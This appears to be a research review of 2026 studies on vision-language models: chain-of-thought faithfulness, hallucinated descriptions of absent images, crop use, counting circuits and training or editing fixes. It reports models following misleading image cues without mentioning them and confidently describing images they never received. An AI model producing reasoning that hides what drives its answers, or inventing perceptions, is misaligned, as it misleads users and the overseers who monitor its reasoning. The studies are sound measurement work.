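A model can mention misleading cues often and still follow them. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes of coloured polygons whose colours it had named correctly. With a misleading mark on the image, the model followed the mark in 44 scenes and didn't mention it in 40 of those. When a written hint supported the same wrong answer, it followed the cues in 49 scenes but was silent in only 6. Two of the three other models showed the same pattern on polygons. On recoloured photographs, however, both errors and silent failures rose in all four models.

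Of the 49 explanations, 35 named only the written hint and 8 named the image mark at all. A score that accepts either cue would hide this difference. It is harder to tell whether explanations that left out the mark were false, because the hint alone might have been enough to mislead the model.

Asking the model to disclose cues doesn't solve the problem either. On 40 of the scenes, the researchers told the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. Silent failures fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the cued wrong answer in 39 scenes.

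### Descriptions of absent images

*MIRAGE*, which found that models keep most of their benchmark scores without images, also examined what they write without them. Its Phantom-0 test asks about images in 20 categories without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluations often add, most did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It often named serious conditions, such as melanoma or a heart attack.

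These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. The researchers then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A detailed visual description is therefore very weak evidence that a model has processed an image. But the experiment doesn't show that models ignore images they do receive, since a question about "this X-ray" implies that an image is present.

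*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tried to correct the behaviour by training the model to refuse when the image was blank or mismatched. The model stopped describing blank images, but it still answered some questions when given the wrong image of the same kind, such as a different scan. It also refused some valid questions.

### Claims to look again

Models that reason at length often write that they will check the picture again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do. They let a model reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image that had a different correct answer. They kept the old reasoning, appended a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and let the model continue. The measure is the drop in accuracy:

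$$\Delta = \text{accuracy without a swap} - \text{accuracy after the swap}$$

The researchers tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks. For four of the models, they also tried a separate user message asking the model to look again. "Thinking" versions are trained to write long reasoning:

| Model | No swap | Swap, model "checks" | Swap, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
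| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The user's request restored most of the lost accuracy, so the models could detect the change. The appended sentence had much less effect, and for the thinking versions it mattered little whether the researchers inserted it or the model had written a similar one itself. Keeping more of the old reasoning lowered accuracy further. Doubling the attention weights on the visual tokens raised the smaller thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, which suggests it had been giving the new image too little weight.

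The test shows that a model tends to follow its earlier text when that text conflicts with the image, even after generating text that claims to check the image. In ordinary use, relying on earlier notes usually does no harm, because the picture doesn't change halfway through. The size of the drop is slightly uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which image the no-swap scores belong to. If the largest model's accuracy on the replacement images was 84.4%, as one table lists it, its drop was about 50 points instead of 55.

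### Boxes and crops

Some models draw a box around part of the image as they reason, call a tool to enlarge that region and receive the crop as new visual tokens. A reader can check whether the region contains the evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores the region and the answer separately, which shows when a model answers correctly but crops an irrelevant region. Even a well-placed crop may not have influenced the answer, because the model can still use the full image and its own text.

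Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this by replacing each crop with a different region of the image while keeping the text. In a second test, they kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. The last column is the share of answers whose crops GPT-4o judged to support them:

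| Model | Wrong crop | Mistakes in text | Crops support answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 | 26.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −3.66 | −17.80 | 61.3% |

For the first two models, the effect of a wrong crop was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their crops, and attribute this to rewards that encourage cropping regardless of what the crop contains. They trained the third model with an extra reward when another model could answer from the crops alone, and made this reward larger for smaller crops. Its crops affected its answers more, but still far less than its text did.

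The test may understate the influence of crops. Most of Pixel-Reasoner's crops were already poor, and replacing one irrelevant crop with another should change nothing. The test also kept any text that a model had written after an earlier crop, so the answer could still depend on what that crop had shown.

Crops have a much larger effect on questions that the model can't answer from the full image. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) selected questions that three open models got wrong at first and right after receiving an enlarged crop of the correct region, but not after a random crop of the same size. They then enlarged the region from the shrunken image that the model had already received, which added no new detail. With images reduced to a seventeenth of their pixels, this corrected 47–73% of the errors, compared with 1–3% for a random region. The researchers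 supplied the correct regions, so the result doesn't show how well models choose their own crops. It is also compatible with the small effects that Liu and colleagues found, because at full resolution the two Qwen models in the study answered 79–84% of V* questions correctly without a crop, which leaves few answers for a crop to change.

In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), the models chose the image regions themselves. Accuracy was 38.6% when the region overlapped the target poorly, 48.6% when it overlapped well, and 39.0% with the full image alone. Part of the difference between poor and good overlap may arise because objects that are easy to find are also easy to reason about.

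*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) separates the need for a crop from the use of its pixels. If $s$ is the score of the correct answer,

$$D = s_{\text{real crop}} - s_{\text{no crop}}, \qquad E = s_{\text{real crop}} - s_{\text{random crop}}$$

Suppose the score is 0.5 without a crop and 0.8 with either the real crop or a random one. Then $D$ is 0.3 and $E$ is 0, so the extra step helped but the contents of the crop did not. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) also separates the effect of the returned crop from the effect of requesting one, and finds many cases in which the returned crop did not account for the answer.

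### The case for reading it anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-cue test counts reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete, since no short text can report everything in a large computation. When they allowed more computation for the answer, the rate at which models mentioned written hints rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, for example which arguments the model writes down, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They tested hints in text, so the higher rates may not apply to image cues, which models mention less often.

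The written reasoning affects answers, as Liu and colleagues' inserted mistakes show, but its steps may matter less than its conclusion. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. It answered 3 correctly when it continued from its own misled reasoning, and 30 when it continued from reasoning it had written without the cues. It answered 38 correctly when given only the answer it had reached without the cues. Given the reasoning from that run with the answer edited out, it answered 1 correctly, although the editing left mostly generic remarks.

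Reasoning can still improve performance. In Shi and colleagues' table, the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL scored 7 to 8 points higher than the others before any swap, though their training also differed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but verifying it before treating it as an explanation.

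A reader can use a model's written reasoning to catch errors without knowing their cause. In one of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples, the reasoning describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, but ends with the answer that the refrigerator is closer. The contradiction is enough to reject the answer, even though the text never mentions the cue. Such reversals were more common when a cue opposed the correct answer, but less common with image cues, which models are also least likely to acknowledge.

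## Whether these findings have produced stronger models

A reader who spots a contradiction in a model's reasoning can reject that answer, but to improve the model, developers must use the diagnosis to change its training, its weights or the way it runs.

### Comparing with a change of equal cost

A higher score after such a change doesn't show that the diagnosis helped, because extra training of many kinds can raise a score. A fair test also needs a control, a change that costs as much but ignores the diagnosis. If $S_0$ is the original score, $S_D$ the score after the change based on the diagnosis and $S_C$ the score after the control, then

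$$\text{total gain} = S_D - S_0, \qquad \text{gain from the diagnosis} = S_D - S_C$$

Suppose a model scores 60. Training it on 8,000 images chosen with the help of a diagnosis would raise the score to 64, and training it on 8,000 ordinary images instead would raise it to 63. The diagnosis therefore accounts for only one of the four points gained.

The comparison should use tasks that the training didn't cover and also test other abilities, since a model that gets better at counting but worse at reading isn't clearly stronger. The right control depends on the diagnosis. If researchers blame certain layers, for example, they should make the same change to other layers as a control. Fu and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned one part at a time and usually gained most from fine-tuning the language model, the part they had blamed.

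### Strengthening a counting circuit

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed a new training method from an analysis of individual attention heads. They criticised earlier counting studies for relying on probes, because on simple synthetic images a probe can count with over 99% accuracy even before the model has processed the input. They instead used causal patching on pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of black dots.

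In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the visual tokens determined the count up to about layer 15. After that, the last token of the prompt determined it, with the effect peaking at layer 23. Patching the words of the question made almost no difference, so counting seems to use the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for recognition.

The researchers then patched one attention head at a time and found that 43 of the 784 heads mattered for the count. To find out what these heads do, they used the fact that an attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head:

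$$\hat{x} = \sum_i h_i W_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $W_i$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that applies to it. Their tool, HeadLens, translates each term into words separately, much as LogitLens translates a whole vector. They describe four groups of heads:

- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and yield words for colours and shapes.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and yield number words.
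- Counting aggregation heads, near the end, attend less to the image and often yield the model's final answer.
- Two awareness heads respond to whether any object is present and to how hard the counting is.

These groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The paper identifies routing heads by the number words they yield, but elsewhere describes them as not directly encoding numbers.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model on 8,000 synthetic images of one to ten dots or polygons. In the layers that the analysis had singled out, they added a loss that pulls attention towards the objects:

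$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} = -\sum_j g_j \log q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of the attention to the image that goes to visual token $j$, and $g_j$ is the desired share, which is highest near the objects' centres. They also adjusted the attention scores of the important heads to sharpen their focus. The table averages accuracy over two counting tests with realistic images and three general tests (MMMU, RealWorldQA and MathVista):

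| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Counting | General |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.14 | 58.05 |
| Fine-tuned on the synthetic images | 70.73 | 59.08 |
| With the attention loss added | 72.83 | 59.45 |
| With the important heads sharpened too | 74.49 | 59.59 |

The paper reports total gains of 8.36 points on counting and 1.54 on the general tests. Plain fine-tuning on the same images accounts for 4.59 and 1.03 of those points, so the steps based on the internal analysis add about 3.8 points on counting and only 0.5 on the general tests.

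Even the smaller figures may overstate the value of knowing the circuit, because the attention loss gives the model each object's location, which could help in any layer. Che and colleagues also applied the loss to single layers and report that the layers their analysis picked out consistently gave gains. This supports the diagnosis only to the extent that the other layers gained less.

The sharpening step is also hard to interpret. The method multiplies a head's attention scores by 1.2 times the head's importance. The highest importance listed in the paper is 0.801, so the multiplier would be at most about 0.96, which would flatten attention instead of sharpening it. The researchers probably rescaled the importance values first.

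Results on larger counts are better evidence that the model learned something general about counting. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on at most ten objects, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 48.2% on images with 11 to 20 dots, and from 10.4% to 18.3% on images with 21 to 30. In Pang and colleagues' miniature model, by contrast, accuracy on images dropped to zero just beyond the trained range.

### Why counting practice might help with other tasks

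Che and colleagues attribute the general gains to heads that counting shares with other tasks. They listed the 20 most important heads for each task. The lists for counting and the reasoning tasks had more than ten heads in common, which is over a third of the heads that appear on either list. Two random lists would share about half a head on average. Naming colours had little overlap with the other tasks.

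The overlap is striking, but the researchers used it to explain a gain they had already observed, which they describe as unexpected. A stronger test would use the overlap to predict which of several new training tasks will help, then train on each to check.

They trained one comparison model to name the colour or shape of a single object, and its average on the general tests fell by 0.3 points. This suggests that training on simple pictures alone isn't enough, but the comparison also used 4,960 images instead of 8,000, one object per image and a different set of trainable weights. The task may also have been too easy, since the model could already name 78.1% of the shapes. A better control would be a task that is as hard as counting but uses few of the same heads.

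### Rewards and attention

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, started from the answers that models get wrong. They tested four models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks and tried to repair each error in two ways. For perception, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model answered again with this description. For reasoning, the original model described the image and the stronger model answered from its description. If $F$ is the set of errors, and $P$ and $R$ are the errors that each repair corrects, then

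$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

An error can count towards both perceptual and reasoning headroom. On MME, Gemma-3-27B had 79% perceptual headroom and 51% reasoning headroom, while Qwen3-VL-2B had 55% and 70%, so one benchmark can expose different weaknesses in different models. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning, perceptual headroom was larger than reasoning headroom for all four models.

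The two measures aren't fully comparable, however. The perceptual repair can succeed with a description from either of two stronger models, shown with or without the image, so it has up to four attempts. The reasoning repair has two, and counts only if the stronger model can also solve the question from the image. On multiple-choice questions, more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. Some percentages are also based on few errors, since a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly leaves only 20 to analyse.

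Reinforcement learning raised scores less on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom, and more where the reasoning repair covered more of the correctable errors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way rewards reach attention. The visual information that a generated token $t$ collects in an attention layer is

$$h_t = \sum_j a_{tj} v_j$$

where $a_{tj}$ is its attention to visual token $j$ and $v_j$ is what that token supplies. Writing $z$ for the model's output scores, the effect of attention on the training loss is

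$$\nabla_a \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

The last factor describes how the output scores should change, and the other two convert this into a change in the visual information and then in attention. Some methods add a reward for good perception or give more weight to words that depend on the image, but both change only the last factor. No term in the formula compares the parts of the image the model attended to with the parts it should have attended to.

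The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that an indirect training signal is weak, because it applies to every internal quantity in a network that learns from its outputs, including those that training improves easily. The experiments are more informative. Strengthening the perception reward or the weighting of words did not bring systematically larger gains on benchmarks where perception had more room to improve. A stronger setting of OPAD, an earlier method that trains attention directly, removed most of the disadvantage on those benchmarks. But OPAD's average scores were about the same as ordinary GRPO's, so training attention directly isn't enough to help overall.

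### Copying the attention of the best answer

The new method, GRAD, uses the several answers that GRPO already samples for each question. It takes the one with the highest reward, or the shortest if several tie, and trains the worse answers to distribute their attention over the image in the same way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \max(-A_i, 0)\, D(p_i, p_{\text{best}})$$

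Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $B$ is the set of answers with a negative advantage. The distribution $p_i$ gives the share of attention that each visual token receives, averaged over the answer's words. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. An answer's mismatch counts more the further its reward falls below the group's average. The method needs no marked image regions or extra answers.

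Yang and colleagues trained two small models on the same 47,000 or so questions with each method. The average scores on seven benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| OPAD (attention) | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| VPPO (weights on words) | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| Vision-SR1 (perception reward) | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

GRAD beats GRPO by 2.9 and 2.5 points with similar compute. Another experiment is an even closer control because it keeps the extra loss but copies the attention of a randomly chosen answer. In a version of GRAD that also matched attention to the text, this random choice lowered the 2B model's average from 47.9 to 45.5, which is below GRPO's, so it matters which answer is copied. Of the studies discussed here, the GRAD study comes closest to the standard, although each result comes from a single training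 run.

The gain also depends on $\lambda$. Making it five times larger or smaller lowered the average by about two points, which removes most of the advantage over GRPO.

It is less clear that GRAD works by correcting perception. Its advantage over GRPO was 3.1 and 2.2 points on PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, and 3.0 and 3.4 points on math problems with diagrams. If GRAD specifically corrected perception, one might expect a larger advantage on PerceptionBench than on the math problems. There is better evidence for this explanation in the perceptual headroom, which fell on five of the seven benchmarks after GRAD and on two after GRPO.

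GRAD also gets its best results when it applies its loss only to the last layer's attention. This is surprising because knockout and pruning experiments suggest that much of the visual information has already reached the text by that layer, and that models can use other routes when one connection is missing. The loss may work by changing earlier layers, since the last layer's attention depends on the vectors they produce.

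### Teaching a model to picture code

The diagnosis in *A failure of Imagination* concerns inputs that contain no image. The paper uses short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. Counting each kind of shape is fairly easy from the finished picture but hard from the code, because the model must work out which lines belong together and what angles they form.

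Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, Mistral's vision-language model, counted far better from pictures than from code. On the code, they did about as well as the text-only language models they came from, which suggests that training on images had not taught them to visualize what they read.

Probes gave the same result. One kind predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the language model's vectors for the code. Another learned to match those vectors to DINOv2's vectors for the finished pictures. Both did much better on trained models than on models with random weights, but generally no better on vision-language models than on text-only ones. This is compatible with Buzeta and colleagues' finding that image training may help a model retrieve facts from long lists, since keeping track of items in a list doesn't require picturing a scene.

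To correct the fault, the researchers made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The frozen teacher saw the picture and the student saw only the code. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's vectors at the position just before the answer:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{h}_S^{\ell} - \hat{h}_T^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_S^{\ell}$ and $\hat{h}_T^{\ell}$ are the student's and teacher's vectors at layer $\ell$, each scaled to length 1. $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the size of each vector. The training included no requests to count and no correct counts. It used drawings with up to four shapes, yet the student also improved on programs that drew up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

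The comparison is only with the two unmodified models, so it lacks a control given the same amount of training. A second student could learn to predict the text of the same programs for as long, which would show how much of any improvement comes from practice with this kind of code. A third could learn to match the vectors for the wrong pictures. If only the original student improved, the link between picture and code would be the likely cause. Even then, the student might have learned a method for grouping lines without forming anything like a picture.

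Other abilities also declined slightly. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.49% to 70.14%, and the average on common-sense questions fell from 60.33% to 59.10%. The researchers call this little to no degradation and present the method as a proof of concept on one artificial task.

### Attribution as a training signal

Input attribution can also guide training. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed an attribution method, VTRACE, for long answers in which visual information passes through several words before it reaches the conclusion. They first estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later token, and put these values in a matrix $W$. They then add up the routes of every length:

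$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer routes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose an image patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", which contributes 0.8 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, five times its direct contribution. In one of the paper's examples, the key patch, which shows an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by its single best route and 2nd when all routes were counted.

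Image patches still tend to score lower than words, so the method rescales their scores. It measures how much less likely the answer becomes without the image, without the text and without both, then uses this to set the image's share of the total score. Yuan and colleagues report that using the attributions to guide further training improved visual reasoning. A control that shuffled the scores among the tokens and left the rest of the training unchanged would test how much the attributions themselves contributed.

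*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) instead adds a loss that pulls attention towards regions that people have marked with boxes or points, or that are derived from the geometry of a synthetic image. The paper presents clearer attention maps as a further benefit. But a model trained to produce such maps will tend to produce them whether or not its answers depend on the marked regions, so the maps become weaker evidence of which regions the model used.

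### Editing vectors to prevent hallucination

Other researchers edit a model's vectors or weights to stop it from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. If a direction $u$ of length 1 represents the unwanted tendency, the simplest edit removes it from a vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The methods differ in how they find the direction and what they do with it. *VCE* (2026) changes small details of an image, looks for the directions in which the model's activations diverge when it hallucinates, and removes them from the weights in advance, so the edited model runs as fast as before. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucination to visual information becoming entangled with language patterns in the deeper layers. They isolate a visual direction and strengthen it only at the depth where they find it suppressed. They report about 19% less object hallucination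 than the best earlier methods, with general reasoning intact.

*HulluEdit* (2026) divides each vector into visual evidence, conflicting expectations from language and a remainder. Because these parts are at right angles to one another, the method can reduce the second without changing the first. The paper presents this as a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only at the point of the edit. For example, if a vector is (3, 4), where the first number is visual and the second comes from language, halving the second gives (3, 2). Language models rescale vectors between layers. Scaling both vectors to length 1 gives about (0.60, 0.80) and (0.83, 0.55), so the edit has increased the visual number. The guarantee also can't ensure that the method assigned all the visual evidence to the right part.

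Editing a model can have side effects. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) found that the edited model attends less to the image when the direction used for the edit comes from comparing texts alone. Such a model might name fewer absent objects but also use less information from the image.

A model can also score better on a hallucination test because it answers "yes" more or less readily. Suppose a test covers 50 objects that are present and 50 that are absent. A model that answers "yes" for 45 of the present objects and 15 of the absent ones gets 80 right. If it starts answering "yes" less readily, for 42 of the present objects and 8 of the absent ones, it gets 84 right even though its perception of the images hasn't improved.

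*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) raises this problem for contrastive decoding, which reduces hallucination by comparing a model's predictions with those it makes from a distorted input. The study also found that always choosing the most likely word gives better results on POPE than sampling words at random, so a method can seem to help just by making the model's choices less random. It recommends reporting how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to changed decoding behaviour. It recommends controls that always choose the most likely word and controls that apply a change with no meaningful structure.

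These criticisms don't directly refute the editing methods, which work differently, but they weaken one common argument for editing, because *HulluEdit* counts contrastive decoding among the methods it outperforms. A structureless control for an edit would alter a random direction in the same layer by the same amount. Showing that an edit reduces hallucination more than rival methods doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on having found the right direction.

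### Progress without looking inside

Developers can also improve models by training several versions and keeping the one with the best scores. *MM1* judged connector designs this way. This approach needs no theory of how the model works, and it measures the result developers care about. Its main drawback is the amount of training it requires, which internal measurements can sometimes reduce. RAVEL's predictions about pairings of encoder and language model are an example, although checking them required training every pairing.

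Ordinary development achieved more than counting practice on the three general tests in *Counting Circuits*. Before any intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 6.8 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more than four times the gain from that practice. Che and colleagues note that the newer model's training included additional counting data. The comparison is also uneven, since a new generation takes vastly more training than 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons. For a narrow fault, a small, targeted change can evidently help more than a new generation does. The newer model was no better at counting in photographs (58.75% against 58.79%), while the targeted training raised the older one to 64.15%.

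However, a diagnosis may not carry over from one model to the next. Che and colleagues saw the count transfer to the last prompt token in three newer models, but not in LLaVA-1.5. The layers they chose for the attention loss also differed: 2 and 18 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL, 17 to 19 in Qwen3-VL, and 0 and 14 in LLaVA-1.5. So the many findings that rest on LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to where a current model needs repair. Repeating the analysis can be quick, though, as HeadLens took under a minute to examine all the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

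These studies also leave open whether the gains would hold in much larger models. Che and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues trained models of 2 and 4 billion. *A failure of Imagination* tested for the fault in models of up to 72 billion parameters but, to save computation, tried the remedy only on a model of 7 billion. Counting practice improved Qwen3-VL by 1.93 points on the general tests and the older Qwen2.5-VL by 1.54, so the gains don't obviously shrink as models improve. But those two models are of similar size, so comparing them can't show what would happen at ten or a hundred times the size.

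Only the developer of a closed model can train its attention or edit its vectors. Outsiders could still estimate its perceptual and reasoning headroom, which takes only images, questions and written answers. Yang and colleagues got their repairs from two stronger closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna. To diagnose the strongest model available, though, researchers would need another source of better descriptions, such as people.
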